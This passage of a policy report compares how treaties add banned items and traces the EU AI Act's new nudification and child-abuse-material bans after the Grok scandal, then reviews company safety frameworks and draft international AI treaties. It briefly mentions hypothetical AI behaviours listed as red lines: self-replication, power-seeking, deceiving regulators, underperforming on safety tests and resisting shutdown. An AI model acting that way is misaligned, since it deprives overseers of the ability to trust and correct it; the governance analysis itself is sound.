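The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) regulates trade in over 40,000 species. Appendix I bans commercial trade except in unusual circumstances, while Appendix II allows controlled trade. Any party can propose a species for either appendix, and a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting adopts the proposal (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 23 November*, 2025).

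A listing normally takes effect 90 days after the meeting. During those 90 days, a party can enter a reservation, after which the treaty treats it as a non-member for trade in that species. Iceland, Japan and Norway have used reservations to keep trading in whale products among themselves.

The parties to CITES made 82 new listings at their 2025 meeting in Samarkand, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *CITES CoP20 concludes with roadmap to enhance wildlife trade regulation*. Every proposal on sharks and rays passed, covering more than 70 species, although a coalition of fishing industry associations had raised concerns (SeafoodSource's *CITES adds broad protections for sharks*). The Save Our Seas Foundation recalls that when the whale shark was first listed in Appendix II more than 20 years ago, conservationists thought it nearly impossible to get sharks discussed at all. In 2025 the parties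 moved it to Appendix I by consensus.

A proposal on eels did much worse. CITES has restricted trade in the critically endangered European eel since 2009. Farmers cannot breed eels in captivity, so they buy wild-caught young ones, and the young of different species look almost identical. Smugglers can therefore label European eels as a species that is legal to trade. The European Union, Honduras and Panama proposed to close this gap by listing all eels, which is like listing a whole family of chemicals in one entry.

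They lost by 100 votes to 35 in a secret ballot, according to *Eight pieces of good news and two pieces of bad news* (2025), an account by the campaign group Robin des Bois. They needed 90 of the 135 votes cast. Japan, a leading consumer of eels, led the opposition, and China, the United States and Canada had also announced their opposition. The parties later agreed on a framework for managing all eels, through a resolution and other decisions that do not change the appendices.

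### Marine geoengineering

The London Protocol restricts dumping waste at sea. In the 2000s companies became interested in ocean fertilisation, adding iron or other nutrients to seawater so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. A company doing this could argue that it was not disposing of anything, so the protocol's rules did not clearly apply.

In 2008 the members declared that ocean fertilisation should not be allowed except for legitimate scientific research, and in 2010 they added a framework for assessing research projects. Neither step was a binding amendment. In 2012 a private venture spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific off western Canada, and in 2013 the parties adopted an amendment.

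The amendment's new article covers only the activities listed in a new annex. So far the annex lists only ocean fertilisation, which governments may permit for research. The IMO, the UN shipping agency that hosts the protocol's secretariat, describes the amendment more broadly in *Marine geoengineering*, as a ban on all marine geoengineering with an exception for listed research.

The amendment needs ratification by two-thirds of the protocol's 55 parties, or 37. Six had ratified it by January 2025, according to Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025). At that rate, it would take effect in the 2080s. At their 2025 meeting, the parties drew up a plan to encourage ratification. Until the amendment takes effect, they rely on the 2008 and 2010 resolutions, which the London Protocol (2013) amendment decision kept in place.

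The protocol has a faster route for changing its annexes. In November 2006 the parties used it to permit the storage of carbon dioxide under the seabed, and the change took effect after 100 days for every party that had not refused it. The faster procedure probably mattered more than the fact that the change relaxed the rules, though that may also have made it easier to accept. A 2009 amendment to the main text would also relax the rules, by allowing exports of carbon dioxide for storage, but it still lacks enough ratifications. If the geoengineering amendment ever takes effect, the parties will be able to add further techniques to its annex by the 100-day route.

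### The cases side by side

The last column counts from the first formal proposal or expert recommendation unless it gives another starting point.

| Item and treaty | Trigger | Proposer | Expert body | Decision rule | Who is bound | Years to binding effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFCs, Montreal Protocol | Rapid growth of a climate-warming substitute | Micronesia and Mauritius, then others | Panel compared costs and benefits | Consensus, or two-thirds as a last resort; then 20 ratifications | States that ratify | Almost 10 |
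| Novichok agents, Chemical Weapons Convention | Salisbury poisoning | United States, Canada and the Netherlands; Russia | Scientific Advisory Board recommended considering changes | No objection in 90 days; otherwise consensus or two-thirds | All parties | 2 from the poisoning; 9 from the board's first review |
| MCCPs, Stockholm Convention | Evidence of persistence and harm | Britain | Committee recommended listing | Consensus, or three-quarters as a last resort | All except states that refuse or must ratify first | Almost 6 |
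| Chrysotile, Rotterdam Convention | Evidence of cancer | Submitted to the conference in 2006 after expert review | Committee recommended listing | Consensus only | All parties, if adopted | Blocked for 20 |
| Two nitazenes, 1961 drug treaty | Deaths and spreading use | WHO | WHO committee recommended control | Majority of a 53-state commission | All parties | 0.5 |
| All eels, CITES | Smuggling of a protected look-alike | European Union, Honduras and Panama | No binding expert recommendation | Two-thirds of those voting | All except states with reservations, if adopted | Rejected, 16 years after controls on the European eel |
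| Ocean fertilisation, London Protocol | Commercial plans and experiments at sea | Parties to the protocol | Scientific groups advised | Two-thirds of those voting; then ratification by two-thirds of parties | States that ratify | Not in force 17 years after the first resolution |

The starting points are not fully comparable. Nitazenes had been killing people for several years before WHO recommended these two, and doctors knew that asbestos was dangerous long before 2006. The half-year for nitazenes covers only the legal process, which is just part of the delay that matters to the people at risk.

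### Why some additions succeed

Chlorpyrifos is the best test of the rules, because two treaties dealt with it at almost the same time. In spring 2025 the Stockholm and Rotterdam conferences met together in Geneva, with mostly the same governments present. The governments agreed to eliminate the pesticide under the Stockholm Convention. Days later, according to IISD's *BRS COPs Protect Health and Environment by Making Visible the Invisible*, they could not agree under the Rotterdam Convention even to share information about trade in it.

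The science and the industry were the same at both conferences, so the different outcomes must be largely due to the treaties' rules. Under the Stockholm Convention, a reluctant government faced a possible vote, but it could also ask for an exemption or refuse the listing for itself. The Rotterdam Convention provided for none of these. One chemical isn't enough to show which of them mattered most.

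Votes seem to matter most when the objectors are few. Six states could block chrysotile under a consensus rule, but under a three-quarters rule they would have needed allies. Bélanger and Morin point out that governments often reach consensus by working out how a vote would go, so a voting rule can have an effect even if nobody uses it. But voting did not get the eel proposal through, because most of the governments voting opposed it. The parties adopted HFC controls by consensus, though only after years of objections from India and the Gulf states.

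The London Protocol's amendment is held up because inaction counts as refusal. The voting rule is not the obstacle, since the parties adopted the amendment without trouble. Few governments have an urgent reason to spend parliamentary time on an activity that hardly anyone carries out, and some are unsure about the policy. Columbia Law School notes that members disagree over whether companies should be free to remove carbon at sea commercially. Under an opt-out rule, governments that never made a decision would have been bound years ago.

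Ratification can work if the threshold is low, as it was for the Kigali Amendment, which needed only about a tenth of the members. By January 2025, six of the London Protocol's members, also about a tenth, had ratified its geoengineering amendment. With Kigali's threshold, that amendment could already be in force, although it would bind only those six.

Expert advice helps get an item onto the agenda and gives governments a reason to act that is harder to dismiss as political. The Stockholm committee's 25 successes and WHO's quick results fit this explanation. Chrysotile is the clearest counterexample, because experts have given the same advice for twenty years and the conference has still not acted. An expert recommendation seems to lead to action only when its opponents cannot simply block it.

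Industry opposition explains much of why the chrysotile and eel proposals failed. Novichok agents and nitazenes were easier to list because no lawful industry defends them. But chlorpyrifos and MCCPs were listed despite having many commercial users, and the shark listings passed despite the fishing industry's concerns. Exemptions probably made the difference for the two chemicals. The ocean fertilisation amendment has stalled even though very little industry is involved.

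The availability of substitutes helped get HFCs added but has not been enough to get chrysotile asbestos added. Countries that ban all asbestos make roofs and pipes from other materials, but those substitutes don't help companies that mine chrysotile.

Funding was essential to the Kigali Amendment, but Novichok agents, nitazenes and sharks were all added to other treaties' lists without a comparable fund. Funding probably matters most when poorer countries must replace equipment on a large scale to comply, and much less when a government only has to ban something or issue permits.

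A shocking event can speed up an addition, as the Salisbury poisoning did for Novichok agents. But no such event preceded the listing of HFCs or MCCPs, and the iron experiment in the Pacific led to an amendment that most parties have not ratified. Asbestos has killed far more people than Novichok agents, but the deaths come decades after exposure and rarely make the news.

Additions are blocked for different reasons, and the most useful distinction is between those that a few governments actively oppose and those that many governments neglect. A vote or an exemption can deal with determined opponents, but it leaves weaker rules or resentful members. When the problem is neglect, the treaty needs a rule that counts silence as acceptance, or at least a low threshold for entry into force. An item that most governments reject, like the eel listing, will fail under any of these procedures.

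### What larger studies add

Seven hand-picked cases are not enough to distinguish between six explanations, especially when several explanations predict the same outcome in the same case. The selection also favours well-known disputes and leaves out chemicals and species that governments never proposed because they expected to lose. It is a small sample too, since Laurens puts the number of international environmental agreements alone at about 3,600.

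Bélanger and Morin studied 691 environmental treaties signed between 1857 and 2015, just under half of which had rules for their own amendment. They sorted 491 such procedures by how much power they leave to a single state, then compared how often parties had amended the treaties.

| What one unwilling state can do | Share of procedures | Average amendments per treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the change for everyone, at adoption or afterwards | 34% | 0.87 |
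| Stop adoption; after that, only keep itself out | 20% | 0.62 |
| Keep itself out, but not stop the others | 39% | 2.75 |
| Neither; it must accept the change or leave | 6% | 1.40 |

Treaties with no amendment procedure averaged 0.10. Parties made the most changes where a majority could adopt a change and the minority could opt out, as under the Stockholm Convention and CITES. Few treaties had rules that bind everyone, and those that did changed about half as often.

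The figures do not prove that opt-outs cause more amendments. More than half of the procedures written for annexes let states opt out, and negotiators create annexes because they expect to update them. Treaties with opt-outs also tend to be larger, with a median of 38 parties, compared with eight where every state has a full veto. The London Protocol's rule for amending its main text also belongs to the group with more amendments, but that has not led its members to ratify.

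*Checking for Updates* (Laurens, Hollway and Morin, 2023) tracked 371 environmental treaties over time and found that more than half had never changed. Treaties with a regular meeting of governments were amended at more than four times the rate of those without one, and treaties with an amendment procedure at about five times the rate of those without. These estimates control for subject matter, size and other features, but treaties that negotiators expected to revise may still differ in ways the data don't capture.

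Formal channels for outside advice, such as scientific committees and public participation, showed no reliable benefit. This is consistent with the chrysotile case, but the measure combines bodies with very different powers. A committee like Stockholm's, which must recommend a chemical before the conference considers it, may be more effective than average.

The same study found that treaties changed more often when their original signatories tended to disagree in votes at the UN General Assembly. One possible reason is that divided states sign a modest agreement first and fill in the difficult parts later. But the study counts every kind of formal change, including new funds and institutions, so it does not show that divided states more readily agree to add an item to a ban.

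## Which AI prohibitions have already been widened?

The European Union has added two bans to its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. They cover AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, often called nudification apps, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans began to apply on 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the scandal that prompted them.

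EU laws bind all 27 member states without ratification, and the authorities can fine companies that break them, so this addition was easier to make than most of the additions to the treaties. A worldwide agreement on AI would probably have neither advantage.

### Two lists with different rules

Article 5 of the Act originally banned eight practices:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
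- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause significant harm
- scoring people on their social behaviour and treating them unfairly as a result
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone
- scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
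- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- identifying people in public in real time for law enforcement, with some exceptions

A separate list in Annex III covers high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or assessing migrants at a border. Companies may sell systems for these uses if they meet requirements such as those on data quality and human oversight.

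The two lists have different procedures for additions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a use to Annex III by delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers granted by the EU's lawmakers, the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers. The new use must fall within one of the annex's eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the new bans, either body can stop a delegated act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. One EU government cannot object alone, whereas a single party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can object to a proposed change and send it to a vote. An objection from Parliament or the Council blocks the addition without such a vote.

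The Commission has no such power over the banned practices. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) confirms that Article 5, which lists them, can change only through legislation. The Montreal Protocol similarly distinguishes adjustments from amendments.

Article 112 of the Act requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether either list is out of date and to report its findings to Parliament and the Council, but the Commission does not have to propose any changes.

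### The Grok scandal

In late December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to Grok, its chatbot built into the social network X. Users quickly began asking Grok to undress real women and girls. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 Grok images that the chatbot had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). The New York Times (2026) made a more cautious estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

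Within weeks, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Britain brought forward a law against creating such images. The Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. On 15 January, 57 members of the European Parliament, from the centre-right to the far left, asked the Commission to ban nudification apps under the AI Act, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026).

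The need for a new EU ban was not obvious. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes does not convince* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, initially pointed to existing laws, starting with the Digital Services Act. But that law regulates how platforms deal with illegal content, and does not take an AI tool off the market.

In March, the Commission told members of Parliament that the AI Act's existing bans were not broad enough, according to The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026). According to the Commission's review, the closest bans, on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, cover systems that draw their victims into harmful behaviour, whereas a nudification app harms someone who may never have used it. The Commission could have tried to interpret the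 existing wording more broadly, as the OPCW's members did with their decision on aerosols, but companies would have had good grounds to challenge that reading in court.

### How the ban became law

When the scandal broke, lawmakers were already considering a bill to amend the AI Act. The Commission had proposed the bill, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025 to simplify the Act and postpone some of its duties, and had included no new bans. Parliament's lead negotiators didn't add a ban in their first draft either, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*.

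The Greens/EFA group traces Parliament's version of the ban on non-consensual intimate deepfakes to its own amendment. In the Council, France and Spain led the campaign, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026). Governments added the ban to their draft position at the last minute, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the whole bill, Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position*.

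| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| xAI releases the image-editing feature | Late December 2025 |
| 57 members of Parliament call for a ban | 15 January 2026 |
| Member states add the ban to their draft position | 10 March 2026 |
| Political groups in Parliament agree to include it | 11 March 2026 |
| Parliament and Council negotiators agree on the bill | 7 May 2026 |
| Date of the adopted regulation | 8 July 2026 |
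| The regulation enters into force | 27 July 2026 |
| The ban applies | 2 December 2026 |

The new law entered into force just under seven months after 29 December, the first day in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample, and began to apply a little over eleven months after that date. The last four months gave companies time to change their systems. The addition of Novichok agents became binding 27 months after the Salisbury poisoning.

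The ban would almost certainly have taken longer without the Omnibus. Only the Commission can formally propose an EU law of this kind, and the original AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to adoption. The Act's rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III were also due to apply on 2 August 2026, so anyone who wanted to postpone them needed the Omnibus to pass before then. That deadline made a threat to block the bill unusually effective.

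Parliament approved the bill by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press notice, *AI Act*. The same law postponed the duties for high-risk uses in Annex III by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028. It also reduced the information that companies must publish when they decide that a system used in a high-risk area is not itself high-risk.

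Nine campaign groups, coordinated by the digital rights network EDRi, opposed the whole package in *The AI Omnibus* (2026). They accepted that the harms were severe but objected to using a popular ban to make a deregulatory law look protective. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, answered that the bill gave companies legal certainty, kept the Act's structure and strengthened protection where possible. The Commission had proposed the delays before the scandal, so the ban did not cause them, but it probably made the final bill harder to vote against.

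### What the ban covers

The first addition covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material as an existing EU directive defines it, including wholly synthetic material.

A provider, meaning a company that puts an AI system on the market, breaks the ban if the system is intended to generate such material. It also breaks the ban if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical modification. A deployer, meaning an organisation or professional that uses the system, breaks the ban only by using it to make such material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI privately, so a teenager who uses it at home to make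 a nude image from a classmate's photograph does not break the Act, but may be committing a crime under national law.

| Case | Result under the ban |
|---|---|
| A company sells an app for undressing people in photographs | Illegal, unless the app reliably establishes that the person shown has consented |
| A general image generator undresses real people on request and has no adequate safeguards | Illegal for the provider |
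| Someone substantially modifies a well-protected generator so that it produces such images | The original provider has not broken the ban |
| A business makes ordinary advertisements with a poorly protected generator | Illegal for the provider, legal for the business |
| An app puts a clothed adult in a swimsuit without exposing intimate parts | Outside the ban |
| An editor changes only the background of an existing nude photograph of an adult | Outside the ban |

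The new rule about foreseeable results makes a company responsible for what its product readily does, even if the company never wanted that result. A test based on purpose alone, like the Chemical Weapons Convention's general-purpose criterion, would have covered apps sold for undressing people, but probably not Grok, which xAI sells as a general chatbot.

The Grok scandal led to the ban in the fifth row, but that ban may not cover many of the images that caused the scandal. Users often asked Grok for pictures of women in bikinis and sexual poses, and both of the large estimates count "sexualised" images, a broader category than nude ones.

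### Objections to the wording

EDRi and its partners thought the ban on intimate images was too broad. They feared that its concepts of intimacy and sexual content would affect sex workers, consenting adults, health information and security research, and that companies would filter out lawful material out of caution. They also argued that companies should not be liable merely because someone can trick or adapt a general-purpose system.

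Parliament and the Council answered many of these points in the regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding text. The recitals list the body parts concerned and exclude cartoons, medical images and anything made with the person's explicit consent. They also say the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. Safeguards have to match the state of the art and be reasonable for the system, and the recitals mention open-source releases as a factor.

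These answers do not resolve all of the criticism. A company still has to judge which misuse is "reasonably foreseeable" and which technical changes are "significant", and a cautious company will filter too much. The recitals also leave a gap in the protection for security testing. They protect people who test whether a system will produce child abuse material, if national law gives them a defence, but contain no similar passage for images of adults. Testers could avoid most of this problem by using pictures of people who have agreed to it.

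Companies also lack final guidance. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on the day the bans began to apply and invited comments until 8 January 2027. Companies that break the bans already face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. This may be more useful than fines, because many app makers have little reason to fear a European regulator but still need app stores and search engines to find customers. The day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but few of these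 sites had withdrawn in advance, although the law had been public since July.

### The yearly review came too late

The Commission should have completed its first yearly review in August 2025. It sent the report to the Council on 20 May 2026, thirteen days after the negotiators had agreed on the ban.

The Commission had most of its evidence of the gap about five months before Grok's new feature appeared. It had consulted the member states in May and June 2025 and the public in June and July. It had also examined 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025 in a database run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Roughly a fifth of these were relevant to the banned list, including sexual deepfakes of adults and children. Members of the public had raised the same problem.

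A report delivered on time might not have changed much, however. Most member states at the Commission's meeting on the subject saw no need to change the banned list, and nine confirmed this in writing. They wanted to see how the existing bans worked first. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, recalled that governments had treated bans as "almost toxic" and that only a massive scandal across several countries would have made them consider this one. Andrews reported her account in *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps* in January 2026, during such a scandal, so hindsight may have influenced it, but the governments' replies in 2025 support it.

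EDRi also argued that the lawmakers had bypassed Article 112, the proper route for adding a ban. This objection is only partly right. The yearly review under Article 112 ends in a report, so the EU would have had to pass a law anyway, and Parliament and the Council used their ordinary procedure to pass this one. But a separate proposal would have given the public, including sex workers and victims of abuse, a better chance to comment on the wording. It would also have taken longer, and several governments had decided they could not wait.

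### Other proposed additions

Just over a tenth of the 547 respondents to the public consultation suggested further bans. The Act sets no criteria for adding to Article 5, so the Commission applied two conditions of its own. First, the practice had to undermine EU values or fundamental rights and not already be on the banned list. Second, it had to pose a problem that other EU laws did not solve.

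| Suggested ban | Commission's response |
|---|---|
| AI for developing or spreading malware | Other EU laws seem sufficient; keep watching |
| Emotion recognition in more places, such as migration control | No evidence that the high-risk rules are inadequate; keep watching |
| Manipulative and addictive design | The Act already bans the worst cases, and other laws may cover the rest; keep watching |
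| AI for scams and financial fraud | The Act may already ban it where the financial harm is significant; see how member states apply this test |
| Voice clones in consumer products and AI personas in political messaging | Not serious enough for a ban on present evidence |

The answer on emotion recognition is unconvincing. The Commission found no evidence that the high-risk rules fail to protect people, but those rules have never applied. The Omnibus has now postponed them until December 2027, so nobody can show before then that they are inadequate. EDRi counts emotion recognition by police and border authorities among the gaps the EU ignored while it dealt with nudification. Another is that European companies may still export systems they cannot sell at home.

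The review also led to no additions to Annex III, although the Commission could have started that process itself. For example, members of the public and one government had asked about therapy chatbots. Most of these do not fit any of the uses now listed, and the Commission decided to monitor them. So far the EU has widened the list that needs full legislation but not Annex III, which has a simpler procedure. That procedure still depends on the Commission deciding that it is not too early to act.

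When the Commission sorted the incidents, it set aside those that described only hypothetical risks, so its method favours harms that have already happened. This is a reasonable way to avoid banning products because of rumours, and it works for nudification, where each image harms one person and the evidence accumulates. It would work badly for an AI system that could help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, because the first incident might be the attack itself.

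### Additions to company safety frameworks

The AI companies Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each try to deal with dangers of that kind through a published framework, which lists abilities they consider dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons. Most entries have a capability threshold, a measured level of AI ability at which a rule starts to apply. A model that reaches the threshold usually needs stronger safeguards before release, so these lists resemble the EU's high-risk list more than its banned one.

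In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which already covered dangers such as cyberattacks. The new threshold applies to models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. The company based the addition on its own research into how AI manipulates people. Two months earlier, the EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable models had named harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies should assess. Google had signed the code, which may have influenced the change.

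Five months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had made the opposite decision about a closely related danger. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four main dangers. The 2025 version dropped it, and OpenAI said it would handle the problem through its rules on how models behave and how customers may use them.

OpenAI's 2025 version also set out when a danger belongs on the main list. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either immediate or impossible to repair. Unlike the Commission's review, this test does not require anyone to have been hurt. But because a danger must be measurable, the test leaves out some that researchers cannot yet test well. OpenAI put several of these on a second list for further study, including the possibility that a model deliberately performs badly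 in safety tests.

Under the 2025 policies, the companies themselves decided what to add. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations to the company's leaders, who made the final decision with oversight from a board committee. At Anthropic, the board approved changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the company's directors. The companies relied mainly on their own tests and research, with some advice from outside experts. No government or rival company had to agree, so a company could add or remove a danger as soon as its leaders were persuaded.

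These policies are not law, but an act California passed in September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and give reasons for any important change within 30 days. The act lets companies choose their own thresholds, and a developer does not need the state's permission to weaken its list.

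## What do drafts of an international AI agreement say about additions?

Governments have no shared list of AI dangers to revise, whereas a company can revise its own list once its leaders agree. In September 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign led by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but they had not reached one by early December 2026.

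More than 300 prominent people have signed the call, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) and Ahmet Üzümcü, who headed the OPCW at the time of the Salisbury poisoning. In its detailed plan, which was more modest than its headline, the campaign hoped that by the end of 2026 there would be a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a joint statement by willing governments to launch them. A binding treaty would have come later.

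### What governments have done so far

Some parts of an international AI agreement already exist. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. In 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Council of Europe opened the first binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024. It sets general rules to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not regulate particular technologies.

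The UN has created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was due to meet in Geneva in July 2026. The campaign had hoped that the Dialogue would define red lines. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, was calling for agreed red lines in September, so the Dialogue apparently had not defined them. Türk also wanted independent verification, according to *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (Arete News, 2026).

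Later that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the General Assembly to work toward a common framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Donald Trump told the same session that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI and would encourage the technology instead, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The red lines campaign lists Vice President JD Vance among leaders who have supported binding international guardrails, but Trump's speech is better evidence of American policy.

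On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres urged governments to develop the framework within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He wanted a shared understanding of new risks, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, none of which requires a ban. Guterres is stepping down after ten years in office (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026), so his successor would have to hold governments to the new date.

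### Red lines without a procedure

Scientists drew up one of the first international lists. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading researchers from China and the West, produced it in Beijing in March 2024. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
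- unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the lines above

The scientists said the list was not exhaustive and promised to build on it at later meetings. They did not explain who could propose additions or how they would decide on them. This omission hardly matters in a non-binding statement, but negotiators would have to settle both points in a treaty.

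Parts of the Beijing list can cover new cases without any addition. The terms "unduly" and "equivalent harm" could cover dangers that nobody had in mind in 2024. The line on deception applies to all the lines before it, so if the scientists added a new prohibited ability above it, hiding that ability would be forbidden too. The line on weapons refers to the Chemical Weapons Convention and so includes that treaty's general-purpose criterion. An AI system that helped someone make an unlisted poison for use as a weapon would therefore cross that line.

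The Global Call gives ten examples of possible red lines and endorses none of them. Six are uses of AI, such as controlling nuclear weapons or impersonating humans. The other four concern what AI systems can do, such as replicating themselves without permission or continuing to run when humans have lost control and want to shut them down. The organisers report that participants in each of their six workshops independently raised the same six dangers, among them mass manipulation, offensive hacking and help with weapons of mass destruction. This suggests a first list might be fairly easy to draft, though people who attend workshops on red lines are more likely than most diplomats to want red lines.

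The campaign for AI red lines calls for a treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, a means of verification and an independent body to oversee it, but does not explain how the parties would add to the list. In November 2025, some of the people working on the campaign asked for treaty wording that would let officials update the technical definitions as the science changes. They pointed to the EU's code of practice and guidelines, which are easier to revise than the AI Act, but did not propose a procedure for updating a treaty's definitions.

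### Treaties built on computing power

The draft treaties mostly limit instead how much computation a developer may use to train an AI system, measured in FLOP (basic arithmetic operations). Systems trained with more computation tend to be more capable. Inspectors can count operations during training, but they cannot reliably predict what a system will be able to do before it exists.

An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would ban systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and regulate those above 10²¹. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the ban's threshold. An international agency would adjust both thresholds, but the parties would still have to negotiate its creation. The articles on thresholds give no voting rule, so it is unclear who could change the thresholds before the agency existed.

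Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty that would let developers train systems above a computing-power threshold as long as they passed audits. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI, would set and revise the threshold, and would add other measures if computing power alone proved a poor guide. If the institutes found that a system posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure its development paused.

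This gives the institutes a lot of power without a rule for using it. Scholefield and colleagues want both the United States and China to join, but do not explain what would happen if American and Chinese experts disagreed about a threshold. When they wrote, China had no official institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed procedure for additions. It is a full draft treaty by staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and it defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would ban AI training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval for training above 10²² FLOP, and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.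 An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body under a Director-General would run it.

The draft has three routes for changes:

- **Ordinary technical changes.** The technical body can revise definitions, thresholds and the categories of restricted research. Either Council member can veto a change.
- **Emergency changes.** The Director-General can alter training thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the limits on research immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.
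- **Amendments.** Any party can recommend a change to the main text, but the Council need not adopt it. An amendment takes effect once all Council members agree.

The threshold needs regular revision because developers keep finding more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If a system takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, the amount needed after *t* years is:

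10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ

After three years the figure is about 3.7 × 10²², and after a little over four years it drops below 10²². A developer could then train the same system without even reporting it. The draft's limits on research are meant to slow this trend, but if it continued, the technical body would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year to keep the same abilities under control. These cuts would resemble adjustments under the Montreal Protocol in form, but they would not make the treaty stricter in effect.

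Other dangers would require widening the restrictions. Researchers might develop a kind of AI that needs few specialised chips, or find ways to make existing systems much more capable without further training. Lowering the training threshold would do little about either, so Scher and colleagues let the technical body redefine restricted research, including at researchers' request. Every party would have a representative in the division that handles these requests, giving most parties more say there than anywhere else in the agreement.

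Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from a similar limit on computing power but asks when governments should relax it. He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development safely. The parties would have to accept those conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He proposes no procedure for adding restrictions.

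### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What it lists | Who may propose a change | Who assesses it | How a change takes effect | Parties bound | Catch-all clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | Computing power; human-level and superhuman AI | Not stated | Yearly conference; later an agency | Agency adjusts thresholds; no voting rule given | All, by implication | Yes, for other "highly dangerous" AI |
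| IDAIS, 2024 | Five AI behaviours and capabilities | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None | No, but the list is non-exhaustive |
| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Computing power, possibly with other measures | Not stated | AI safety institutes | Institutes decide; no rule for disagreements | All, by implication | Yes, for any unacceptable risk above the threshold |
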